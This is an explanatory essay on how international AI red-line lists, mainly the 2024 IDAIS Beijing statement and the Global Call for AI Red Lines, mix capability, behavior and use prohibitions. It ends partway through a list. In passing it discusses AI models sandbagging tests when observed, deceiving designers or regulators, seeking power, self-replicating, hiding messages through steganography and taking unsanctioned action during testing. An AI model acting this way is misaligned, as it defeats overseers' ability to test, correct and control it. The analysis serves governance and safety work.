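# Why published international AI red-line lists mix capability, behavior and use prohibitions

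## What an AI red line is and the three kinds of thing it can prohibit

An AI red line is a prohibition on something in AI that those who draw the line consider unacceptable under any circumstances. The idea comes from outside the field. Treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks call for an outright ban rather than careful management, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places AI red lines in that tradition. In March 2024, leading AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for red lines at a meeting in Beijing, which the hosts summarized in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In September 2025, a civil-society campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and offered possible examples.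 Governments and AI companies have also made their own commitments in similar language.

Some items on these lists forbid a system that has a certain ability, some forbid a system from acting in a certain way, and others forbid people from using a system for a certain purpose. Whether a given event crosses a red line depends on which of these the line forbids.

### What makes a prohibition a red line

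The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post on the OECD's AI website supporting the campaign, calls them "non-negotiable". Many items on actual lists have exceptions, which are consistent with these definitions because they are part of the description of what is prohibited. If something fits that description, it is prohibited regardless of its costs and benefits. A line against unauthorized surveillance, for example, prohibits all unauthorized surveillance but does not cover authorized surveillance. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article by members of one of the Forum's expert councils, makes a possible exception for regulated military applications in its line against physical attacks on humans,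 and its line against spreading private information exempts disclosures required by law.

The term has at least two other senses. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, treats a red line as a threshold at which developers or governments must respond on a large scale. Such a threshold need not forbid anything, since a company that reaches it might pause, add protections and then continue. A prohibition often needs a stated level of capability, risk or harm at which it begins, but the level and the prohibition are separate. The *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) reserves the term for behaviors that AI systems must not exhibit. That definition is too narrow for the international lists because it excludes prohibitions that bind people, such as the ban on mass surveillance by AI that the Global Call gives as an example.

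### Capability, behavior, use and outcome

A capability prohibition forbids a system that is able to do X, whether or not it ever does X. An example appears in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which summarizes a closed-door discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants discussed a red line under which publicly deployed systems "must not be able to generate" child sexual abuse material. A deployed system with that ability crosses the line even if nobody ever asks it for such material.

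A behavior prohibition forbids a system from doing X, whether or not someone asked for it. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) that must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. The prohibition still allows the agent to have the ability to spy.

A use prohibition bars people or organizations from using AI for a particular purpose. The OECD blog post distinguishes this from a limit on capability with the example of a ban on AI mass surveillance in public spaces. Under such a ban, a system can be technically capable of the surveillance, but deploying it for that purpose is prohibited, so the system itself doesn't have to change.

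An outcome prohibition stands somewhat apart from these. It forbids causing a specified harm, whatever the design or intent. The World Economic Forum article comes close to one when it rules out AI-generated content that harms people's reputations through false portrayals, since the damage to the person does most of the work in that sentence. (Lawyers and policy researchers slice the field in other ways too: Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, code national rules as capability, use or outcome prohibitions and have no class for behavior.)

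### One hazard in three wordings

Take a cyberattack on a power grid, and let "attack" mean a break-in to the grid's control systems, without the grid company's permission, that cuts off the electricity. Published lists come near to this example. According to the technology news site Silicon UK, the Beijing scientists held that no system should be able to "autonomously execute cyber attacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and the Global Call names the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". A drafter who wanted to forbid the grid attack could write any of the following:

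- Capability: no AI system may be able to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid.
- Behavior: no AI system may carry out a cyberattack on a power grid.
- Use: no one may use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid.

In one hypothetical case, a laboratory security team gives a model an isolated replica of a power grid's control network, and the model brings the replica down. In a second, an agent doing routine software maintenance breaks into a real grid's controls and cuts the power without being asked to. In a third, a human operator orders a system to attack a grid, and it does.

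| Scenario | No system may be able to do it | No system may do it | No one may use a system to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model succeeds only in a test | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| An agent attacks unasked | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| An operator orders an attack and the system carries it out | Breach | Breach | Breach |

In the test scenario, the model breaches the capability wording because it is able to attack a grid, and it would have had that ability even if the laboratory had never run the test. Its success against the replica is only evidence of the breach. A failed test, likewise, does not settle that a model is within the line. The Future Society's report mentions models that behave differently when they know that someone is observing them, and such a model could fail on purpose. Under the behavior wording there is no breach, because the replica is not a grid and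 its owners gave permission. The model did everything that an attack involves, but this shows only that it can attack a grid.

Tests do not always stay contained, though. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Such an event starts as a case of the table's first row and becomes a case of the second.

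When the agent attacks unasked, nobody breaches the use wording, because the company deployed the agent for maintenance and no person used it for an attack. The company may well have been careless, and a negligence law might apply to it, but the use wording does not prohibit carelessness. When the operator orders the attack, the operator breaches the use wording and the system's conduct also breaches the behavior wording, which applies whether or not anyone asked for the attack.

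The use wording in the table covers some cases that the capability wording misses, so the capability wording is not simply the strictest of the three. Suppose a saboteur has a chatbot write convincing emails to grid engineers, gets a password from one of the engineers, and does the rest by hand. He has used an AI system to carry out his attack, but the chatbot has not attacked a grid and could not have done so by itself, so only the use wording applies.

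The word "able" is also ambiguous, because developers add safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and access limits, that keep a model from exercising an ability. Under the definition above, a model that could attack a grid but reliably refuses is still able to attack one. Safeguards don't remove the ability, and according to the OECD post, people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's protections. A drafter could mean something weaker, that the publicly available model, with its safeguards in place, must not be able to do the thing. If an item's text points to the weaker meaning, the verdict has to take that into account.

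A red line that prohibits an outcome would classify the same events differently again. Under a rule that no AI system may cause a blackout, the sealed test is not a breach, and the two real attacks are breaches only because they caused blackouts. A program that balances supply and demand on the grid would also breach the rule if a software error made it trip the lines and cause a blackout, even though nobody attacked anything.

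### The division into uses and behaviors

The campaign literature uses a simpler scheme that divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviors. The usual source is the World Economic Forum article. Nine members of the Forum's Global Future Council on the Future of AI contributed to it, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Unacceptable uses concern how humans might misuse AI, and the article's example is the European Union's restrictions on AI-based video surveillance. Unacceptable behaviors are "actions that AI systems must not take", whether or not a human requested them.

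All nine of the article's sample red lines prohibit behaviors, such as breaking into computer systems, and it discusses uses mainly for contrast. Russell had argued for behavioral red lines before the article came out. Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, reported him telling a Hong Kong conference in January 2025 that general-purpose systems can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to define safety easily, but that it is possible to write down some things they should definitely not do. Such a list gives developers something definite to design against.

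The two-part scheme has no separate place for capabilities. Suppose a developer could prove that its model will never break into a power grid, even though it is capable of doing so. The model would comply with a red line on behavior but violate one on capability. Because capability prohibitions don't concern human use, they tend to be listed among the behaviors. The OECD post, which repeats the scheme, gives as its first behavioral example the requirement that systems be "unable to conduct public surveillance", which is a prohibition on capability.

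The article is not entirely consistent about its second category. Its opening summary refers to harmful *autonomous* behavior, but its later definition includes acts that a human requested. In the third row of the table, where the operator orders the attack, only the use line applies under the summary's wording, while both lines apply under the definition. The definition is more careful, so it is the better one to use.

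The article does not claim to have invented this pairing, and it was not the only one in use. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) referred to "bans on capabilities or applications", which leaves out behavior. But the pairing that spread was uses and behaviors. The Global Call for AI Red Lines used it in its launch press release and still uses it. The Future Society, which helps to run that campaign, has since written of "applications, capabilities and behaviors", although its London report groups the proposals by area of risk rather than by those three categories.

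### How to sort an item

The lists' labels do not separate abilities from acts, so sorting the items takes three steps, starting with the wording of each one.

1. Find the earliest fact that completes a breach. If the existence of an ability is enough, the item is a capability prohibition. If the system must act, it is a behavior prohibition. If a person must apply the system to the forbidden purpose, it is a use prohibition. (If nothing short of the harm will do, it is an outcome prohibition.)
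2. Record the restricted act separately. This is the human act that the item forbids: development, deployment, release or use.
3. Mark the item as mixed when two readings survive.

The second step keeps capability prohibitions from being mistaken for use prohibitions. "No one may deploy a system capable of attacking a grid" restricts a human act, but a deployment breaches it only because of an ability the system already has. The item is therefore a capability prohibition whose restricted act is deployment. A laboratory that builds such a system but doesn't deploy it has not crossed this line, though it would have crossed one whose restricted act was development. "No one may use a system capable of attacking a grid" is also a capability prohibition, because it forbids every use of such a system, including harmless ones such as writing a shopping list.

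Several red lines in The Future Society's report concern steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary-looking output. One would ban the deployment of models that "exhibit the capability" for it, which is a capability prohibition with deployment as the restricted act. Another would ban covert collusion itself, to ensure that models "cannot develop or employ" hidden channels. This item is mixed because it bans an act while its stated aim is that models lack an ability, and the wording leaves unclear which one determines its category. An item may also be mixed because it joins two rules. The report's line on autonomous weapons forbids using AI to attack human targets without meaningful human control, and also forbids deploying any system that cannot tell combatants from civilians. The first rule is a use prohibition. The second is about an ability the system lacks, which the definition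 does not quite cover, but it belongs with the capability prohibitions because it still concerns what the system can do, whether or not it has acted.

These classifications interpret the published wording, not the drafters' intentions, and a careful reader may disagree with some of them. Loose wording can also have its reasons. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* remarked that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it moves from the abstract risk behind it. Borderline classifications therefore need to be argued openly. For example, the World Economic Forum's line against advising on weapons of mass destruction prohibits AI systems from facilitating the development of such weapons by malicious actors. This is better read as a behavior prohibition, because the system breaches it by giving real help, even if the person who asked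 never acts on it, and the line places no duty on that person. It could also be called a use prohibition, since there is no breach without a malicious person.

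## The scientists' list: the Beijing statement of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings at which senior AI scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and the West, draft joint statements on extreme risks. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023. Its participants recommended defining red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, including all its copies, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from CHAI, the Berkeley research center that Stuart Russell founded. The second meeting, in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, produced a first list of red lines.

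The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. Twenty-four people signed the statement. According to the signatory list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they included Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell, the former diplomat Fu Ying, the philosopher Toby Ord, and executives from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Most of the rest were computer scientists and governance scholars. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* also mentions UK government officials, but the IDAIS list shows none. Since even this narrow group of signatories wrote a mixed list, a broad coalition can't be the only cause of mixing.

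IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed red lines in AI development as "an international coordination mechanism" and compared the task to the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later dialogues. On the second day of the meeting, they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

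### The five items

All five items have AI systems as their subject, so the verb usually decides the class.

| Item | Deciding words | Class | Exception or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself" | Capability | Explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | "take actions" | Behavior | Only undue increases in power and influence |
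| Assisting weapon development | "increase the ability of actors" | Mixed: capability or behavior | The increase must be substantial |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute" | Capability | Serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | "able to consistently cause" a misunderstanding | Capability, concerning the other four lines | The system must be able to do it consistently |

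The replication item's exception for human approval and assistance fits awkwardly in a prohibition on capability. Needing assistance does limit a system's ability, so it makes sense to forbid a system that can copy itself unassisted. But approval only changes whether the system is permitted to act, not whether it can. Suppose an agent can reach the computer that stores its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and could copy them elsewhere at any time. If its developer approves a copy on Monday, the agent can still make another on Tuesday without approval, so it still violates the item. Approval would matter only if some control, such as a password that a human holds, stopped the agent from copying without it. So the exception makes sense only if "able" has the weaker meaning, which takes access limits and other safeguards into account.

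The item also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", and the exception requires both approval and assistance. A developer who tells an agent to train its successor and then leaves it to do the work has given approval but no assistance. Read literally, the item forbids a system that can train a successor this way.

The power-seeking line is the only one on the list that plainly prohibits a behavior. A system that could gather money, accounts and computing power crosses the line only if it does so unduly. The statement gives no measure of what is undue, though an agent that rents an extra server for its task, with permission, is presumably within the line. It's also unclear whether "actions to unduly increase its power" means actions with that purpose or with that result. If purpose matters, whoever rules on a breach has to establish what the system was trying to achieve.

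The organizers' own summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, turns the power-seeking item into a capability prohibition. It describes the statement as advocating a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators, so the restricted act is development. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a magazine reprint of a later IDAIS statement, inserts the same description of the Beijing lines. The change is large because any system that can make plans and operate computers can probably seek power in some way, and the summary's version would forbid building it.

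The cyberattack item prohibits a capability, although its mention of financial losses may make it look like an outcome prohibition. The losses describe the kind of attack that a system must not be able to carry out, so a system can breach the line before anyone suffers them. The statement gives no figure for a serious loss. The word "autonomously" excludes a system that needs a human operator at each step, even if the two together could do more damage than an autonomous system. (The organizers' summary also loses this limit, because it refers to systems that "enable" cyberattacks.) The item makes no exception for defenders, so a security company whose system can carry out such attacks is over the line even if it only uses the system to find weaknesses in its clients' networks.

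### Two ambiguities in the weapons item

The weapons item forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This refers to people's ability, and the item lacks the words "be able to", which open three of the other items. An increase in people's ability due to a system is called uplift, and the item could forbid either systems that can provide uplift or systems that have already provided it.

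Suppose a developer publishes a model that could coach a novice through designing a chemical weapon, but nobody asks it about weapons in the first week. The model is already in breach if the item forbids the ability to give uplift, but not if it forbids only uplift that has occurred. The item's title, "Assisting Weapon Development", suggests the second reading, since assisting is something a system does. The statement's enforcement plan supports the first, because developers would have to show that their systems are within the lines, and tests before release can only measure the help that a model *would* give. Both readings remain plausible, so the item is mixed. Neither reading requires a weapon to exist, but someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial increase and what to compare it with, such as what the same person could do with an ordinary internet search.

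The item then adds a clause about violating "the biological or chemical weapons convention", which can be parsed in two ways:

- No AI system should violate the conventions.
- No AI system should substantially increase the ability of actors to violate the conventions.

The first parse gives a strange behavior prohibition, because an AI system is not a party to either convention and cannot violate them in the strict sense. The conventions bind states, which in turn must forbid the same activities to people under their jurisdiction. The clause would have to mean that a system must not do what the conventions forbid states to do, such as produce a biological weapon. The second parse avoids this problem because the actors could be states. Under this parse the clause also adds something, since the conventions cover producing and stockpiling weapons as well as designing them. The second parse is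 probably better, although a terrorist group would still not be violating a treaty in the strict sense, so the clause covers the case that most people worry about only if it is read loosely.

### How the deception item protects the other four

The last item is a second-order rule about the others. It forbids a system that can consistently make "its designers or regulators" misunderstand its "likelihood or capability" to cross any of the preceding lines. The words "likelihood or capability" match the two kinds of rule on the list. A regulator who monitors power seeking has to know what a system is likely to do, while one who monitors replication or cyberattacks has to know what it can do. The drafters seem to have had this difference in mind, at least in this sentence.

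Without this item, tests for the others could become worthless. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is as likely as not to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack, and tests it. A model without the ability always fails the test, while one that has the ability and does its best fails one time in ten. If the model fails, the odds that it lacks the ability rise from even to ten to one. But if a model with the ability would fail on purpose, failure is equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay even.

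The item is especially hard to check because a system that breaches it is well placed to hide the breach. The regulator can't rely on a model's answers to determine whether they are misleading, so it needs evidence that the model can't influence, such as records of its training or an examination of its internal workings.

The item is narrower than the word "deception" suggests, since it doesn't cover lying to customers or misleading a regulator about something unrelated to the other four lines. It is also broader in one way, because it doesn't mention intent. A system that consistently gave its designers a false picture of its abilities would breach it even without any aim of deceiving them.

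### What the list leaves out

The list contains no pure use prohibition, even though the statement opens with a warning about unsafe "development, deployment, or use" and names misuse alongside loss of control as a source of catastrophic risk. The list addresses misuse mainly in the weapons item, and even that item applies to the AI system, not the person using it. A terrorist who used a chatbot to plan an attack would not cross any of the Beijing lines himself, and neither would the chatbot if it helped only slightly.

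The omission makes sense if the lines are meant for developers. The signatories called them red lines "in AI development" and wanted enforcement to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", so the lines restrict development and deployment.

### The enforcement roadmap

The second half of the statement sets out how governments should enforce the lines. It calls on them to immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above certain "compute or capability thresholds", so that governments can see the most advanced systems in their territory and stop the distribution and operation of dangerous ones. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training, but can usually test what the model is able to do only afterward. Passing a threshold means that a developer has to register, and is not itself a breach of a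 red line.

Under the roadmap, national regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and an international audit would check each country's rules. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets, but the roadmap doesn't name a body that would decide whether a particular system had crossed a line. It calls for multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" but doesn't describe those mechanisms. It also calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

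The statement's most demanding requirement is that developers "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". It suggests they do so through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This would put the burden of proof on developers, so uncertainty would count against them, whereas under an ordinary prohibition the accuser has to prove a breach.

What the developer must show also depends on the class of the item. For the replication and cyberattack items, it must show that the system lacks an ability. For power seeking, it may concede the ability but must show that the system won't use it in any setting it might encounter. Tests alone are weak evidence for either claim, because they can reveal an ability or a bad act but can't cover every way of bringing one out.

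### Venice, Shanghai and London

The next dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, kept the list and built on the roadmap. Participants worked on proposals to prevent breaches of the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) cites the Beijing lines by name without rewording them and adds "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability indicating that a model may cross a red line or come close. Models below these levels would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

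An early-warning threshold lets a regulator use capability as evidence without prohibiting it. This is particularly useful for power seeking, because a regulator could demand more assurance from the developer of a capable system before any violation occurs. The Venice signatories also said that testing before release is not enough and asked for monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is more important for enforcing a behavior prohibition than a capability prohibition, because the forbidden act may happen only once the system is in use.

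The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was mainly about deception, and half of the Beijing signatories signed its statement. IDAIS summarizes one of its demands as "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls these red lines "behavioral", a word that was probably deliberate, since Concordia's chief executive was among the signatories. The focus on behavior was a change from the Beijing list, which had mostly covered what systems can do.

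The Shanghai signatories also wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. This comes close to what the Beijing deception item forbids, though a system might undermine control without being able to mislead its designers consistently. It may help explain the move to behavior, because a line against acting on an ability can still hold after systems have crossed the line against having it. Neither IDAIS nor Concordia AI gives this as the reason.

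The fifth dialogue took place in London in April 2026. Its signatories included Bengio, Yao and Russell, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration is about cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and doesn't use the term "red line" (full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). It calls on governments and developers to agree, under a legal compact, on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delay in release, which need not be permanent. For biology, it proposes tiers of oversight modeled on laboratory safety levels.

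The London approach to cyberattacks is hard to reconcile with the Beijing list. The 2024 item forbids any system that can carry out a serious attack autonomously. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems can now execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. They recommended giving vetted defenders early access to systems with advanced cyber capabilities while restricting access for malicious actors. They did not say whether any of these systems had crossed the 2024 line. If one has, the London declaration lets defenders use a system that the Beijing item forbids.

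## The campaign's list: the Global Call for AI Red Lines

Unlike the scientists in Beijing, who endorsed five specific red lines, the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines did not endorse any specific lines. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on September 22, 2025, at a UN meeting marking the organization's 80th anniversary. According to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 individuals and 70 organizations had signed. By July 2026, the campaign counted more than 300 individuals and 90 organizations. The individuals include economists, former presidents, and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

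### The signed text and the examples

The text these people signed is four short paragraphs long. It warns of engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and adds that humans may find it increasingly hard to control AI. It then calls for governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement. It doesn't name any ability, act or use to prohibit, because the organizers kept it broad so that many different people could sign.

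The call's most specific request is that the red lines build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are accountable to "shared thresholds". But a threshold need not forbid anything, so even this request does not make clear what kind of rule the signatories want.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists specific red lines in the FAQ on its website, as examples of boundaries that it thinks "can command broad international consensus". The campaign also warns that the answers may not capture every signatory's views, and that it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", since scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, signed the call, but his signature did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons, which appears only among the examples. The examples are therefore poor evidence of what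 the signatories want, but better evidence of what the organizers think a red line should look like.

### The ten examples sorted

In July 2026 the FAQ had ten examples, six of them under the heading of uses and four under behaviors.

| Example | Campaign's heading | Kind found | Restricted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Use | Delegating decisions to AI |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Use | Deployment and use |
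| Mass surveillance | Use | Use | Use |
| Human impersonation | Use | Behavior | Use and deployment |
| Children's safety | Use | Mixed: use or behavior, with added duties | Use |
| Large-scale superhuman persuasion | Use | Mixed: capability and use | Deployment |
| Cyber malicious use | Behavior | Mixed: capability, behavior and use | Uncontrolled release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behavior | Mixed: capability or behavior | Deployment |
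| Autonomous self-replication | Behavior | Capability | Development and deployment |
| Termination principle | Behavior | Capability, in a loose sense | Development |

Only three of the ten are purely the kind of prohibition their heading suggests, and all three are under uses. The list's only pure behavior prohibition is also under uses.

### The examples under "behaviors"

The self-replication example prohibits the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorization. A laboratory breaches it by building such a system, even if the system never makes a copy. The FAQ credits this red line to Chinese and American scientists. It resembles the Beijing item, but the Beijing exception required both human approval and assistance, while here authorization is enough. The FAQ also leaves out the creation of new systems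 of similar or greater abilities, so a system that can train a separate successor may be allowed.

The termination example forbids developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" after humans lose meaningful control of them. A system can breach this line without doing anything. The line fits best among the capability prohibitions, although it concerns people's inability to stop the system.

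Whether people can stop a system depends partly on where it runs. Suppose a developer trains a model in a single data center, where an engineer can cut the power, and then publishes the weights. Once thousands of people are running their own copies, nobody can stop them all at once. The release made the model impossible to terminate, but the campaign's example red line restricts only development.

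The FAQ bases this example on the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society document. Elsewhere, it describes the principle in those guidelines as an obligation to shut a system down when people can no longer ensure meaningful control. A company could fail in this duty to act without breaching the campaign's example, for example by building a system with a working off switch, losing control of it, and leaving it running because it's profitable.

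The cyber example is titled "Cyber malicious use" but is listed under behaviors. Its main sentence prohibits the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". This is a capability prohibition, because it covers agents based on what they can do and restricts something people do, which is release them without control. A company may build such an agent and may presumably give it to vetted defenders, since that would be a controlled release. The Beijing item on cyberattacks had no such allowance. But if an agent escapes from a laboratory on its own and disrupts a power grid, it's doubtful that anyone has crossed the line, because nobody released it. A behavior prohibition would clearly cover that case.

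A longer sentence follows, setting out what the ban includes "at minimum". Its entries are attacks, not releases:

- Mass social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords and the like, at a scale and ease that AI puts within reach of novices. Here a person attacks with the help of AI, so this entry describes a use.
- Autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure that cover every stage, from finding a way in to doing the damage. Here the system acts, so this entry describes a behavior.
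- Finding and exploiting flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, at a pace that defenders can't match with repairs. This entry also describes something a system does, but the threshold moves whenever defenders get faster.

These entries could describe the abilities that make an agent too dangerous to release without controls, which would make the whole example a capability prohibition. They could also be attacks that the line itself forbids, in which case the example combines three kinds of rule. The wording allows both readings, so the example is mixed.

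The example on weapons of mass destruction comes closest to a behavior prohibition, because it forbids deploying systems that "facilitate the development" of such weapons, and facilitating is something a system does. But a company decides whether to deploy a system before the system has helped anyone, so, as with the Beijing weapons item, the line may also cover systems that *could* help. The FAQ also omits the Beijing requirement that the help be substantial, so it might prohibit deploying a model that explains textbook chemistry to a weapon maker.

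The same example mentions systems "that violate the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions". The Beijing statement did not specify whether the systems or the actors they help would violate the conventions. In the FAQ, the systems themselves violate them, which is the stranger reading.

None of the four examples is purely a prohibition on behavior. The campaign's list has no counterpart to the Beijing red line on power seeking, the only Beijing item that plainly prohibited a behavior. It also has no red line against misleading designers or regulators, even though the signed text warns that some advanced systems have already shown deceptive behavior.

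The heading is less confusing if "behaviors" is read as what systems "can do", which is how the FAQ explains the word and how some early readers took it. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, AI behavior concerns the technology's "own capabilities". eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives the "ability to develop chemical weapons" as an example of AI behavior. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, avoids the word and describes the call as seeking prohibitions on what a system may be "built or used to do".

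As an example of how companies already apply behavioral red lines, the FAQ also quotes an OpenAI rule that depends on capability. If a model exceeds a critical level of cyberoffensive capability, the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule applies regardless of what the model has done, and it allows development to resume.

### The examples under "uses"

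The examples on nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are ordinary use prohibitions. A government crosses the nuclear line by delegating launch authority or other critical command decisions to an AI system, even if the system never launches anything. The weapons example restricts deployment and use but not development, so a state could build and store autonomous weapons. The surveillance example prohibits using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) but doesn't limit the systems.

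The impersonation example, by contrast, is a behavior prohibition, because a breach depends on how the system behaves. It prohibits the use and deployment of systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human". Suppose a bank deploys a chatbot to answer questions about accounts, and the chatbot tells a customer that it is a woman named Claire who works at the Leeds branch. The bank never intended this, so it hasn't used AI to impersonate anyone, but it has breached the prohibition by deploying a system that deceives a user.

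The campaign can hardly have meant to ban every system able to deceive, though "systems that deceive" could be read as a capability prohibition of that kind. Almost any modern chatbot can pass for a human in a short exchange, so that reading would ban almost all of them. The example also depends on whether the deception succeeds. If the customer doesn't believe that Claire exists, the chatbot has lied but has not made anyone believe they are talking to a human.

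The persuasion example prohibits deploying systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and "that are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously", for instance through personalized disinformation during an election. The first condition is a capability threshold and the second is about use. A breach requires both, so the line is narrower than a prohibition based on either one alone. It allows a company to deploy a system more persuasive than any human expert, provided that nobody uses it for mass manipulation, and it allows a propaganda agency to flood an election with messages from a mediocre chatbot, because the chatbot's skill is below the threshold.

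A company can test a system's persuasive skill before deploying it, but the manipulation happens later and may be carried out by a customer the company has never met. Under a literal reading of the red line, that customer's campaign would put the company in breach for its earlier deployment, but not the customer, who only uses the system.

The children's safety example prohibits "the use of AI systems from generating" child sexual abuse material, a garbled phrase that seems to run two sentences together. Banning the use of AI systems *for* generating such material would bind people, while stopping AI systems *from* generating it would restrict the systems' conduct, including when a system produced an abusive image in response to an innocent request. Both readings are possible, so the example mixes a use prohibition with a behavior prohibition. It also forbids "facilitating hidden or manipulative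 interactions with minors", which could likewise apply to people or to systems.

The children's example also includes two duties. Systems meant for children should be assessed for their effects on children's rights before deployment and monitored continuously afterward. These duties require action, whereas the FAQ defines red lines as "specific prohibitions". One could restate the assessment duty as a ban on deploying unassessed systems, but that ban would cover even a harmless spelling game. A company can also complete the assessment and still cross the line against manipulation.

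### What changed after the launch

When the campaign launched in September 2025, the FAQ had eight examples. The examples on children's safety and persuasion were added later, and the cyber example had only its main sentence. The other seven had the same wording as in July 2026.

The two headings already divided the list in the same place, with four examples under each. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with the data scientist Gabriel Wang, gives the clearest account of the division. Wang lists nuclear command, autonomous weapons, surveillance with social scoring, and impersonation as limits on how humans may use AI. Under AI behavior he lists disrupting infrastructure, helping to create weapons of mass destruction, and unauthorized self-improvement, and mentions termination straight after them. Datamation and eWeek name only some of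 the examples but put them under the same headings. Wang's paraphrase of the impersonation example, "any use that deceives people", fits its heading better than the campaign's own wording.

At launch, only one of the eight examples was mixed, the one on weapons of mass destruction. By July 2026, four of the ten were. Both new examples are mixed, and the cyber example became mixed when the campaign added the list of attacks. The new text is more specific and refers to human expert levels, novice attackers and the speed of repairs, but the added detail mixes what systems can do, what they do and what people do with them.

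The additions also close a gap between the examples and the signed text. From the start, the signatories had warned of disinformation and of large-scale manipulation, including of children, but the launch examples dealt with neither directly. (Mass unemployment, another of the risks in the signed text, still has no example.)

The new examples probably came out of the six workshops the campaign held in five countries in the six months after its launch. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reports that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The new examples cover the last two. The campaign writes that the six areas surfaced "independently", which is too strong, since it convened all the workshops itself and had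 already published its first eight examples.

### Sorting by domain at the Athens Roundtable

The London discussion in December 2025 was one of these workshops. It was part of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual conference, and had participants from 16 countries. In its February 2026 report, The Future Society cautions that the red lines "do not represent full consensus". They are ideas that gained notable support in group discussions, which were confidential, so the report doesn't attribute them to anyone.

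Although the report names capabilities alongside applications and behaviors, which the FAQ's two headings do not, it sorts its red lines into seven domains of risk:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- CBRN threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
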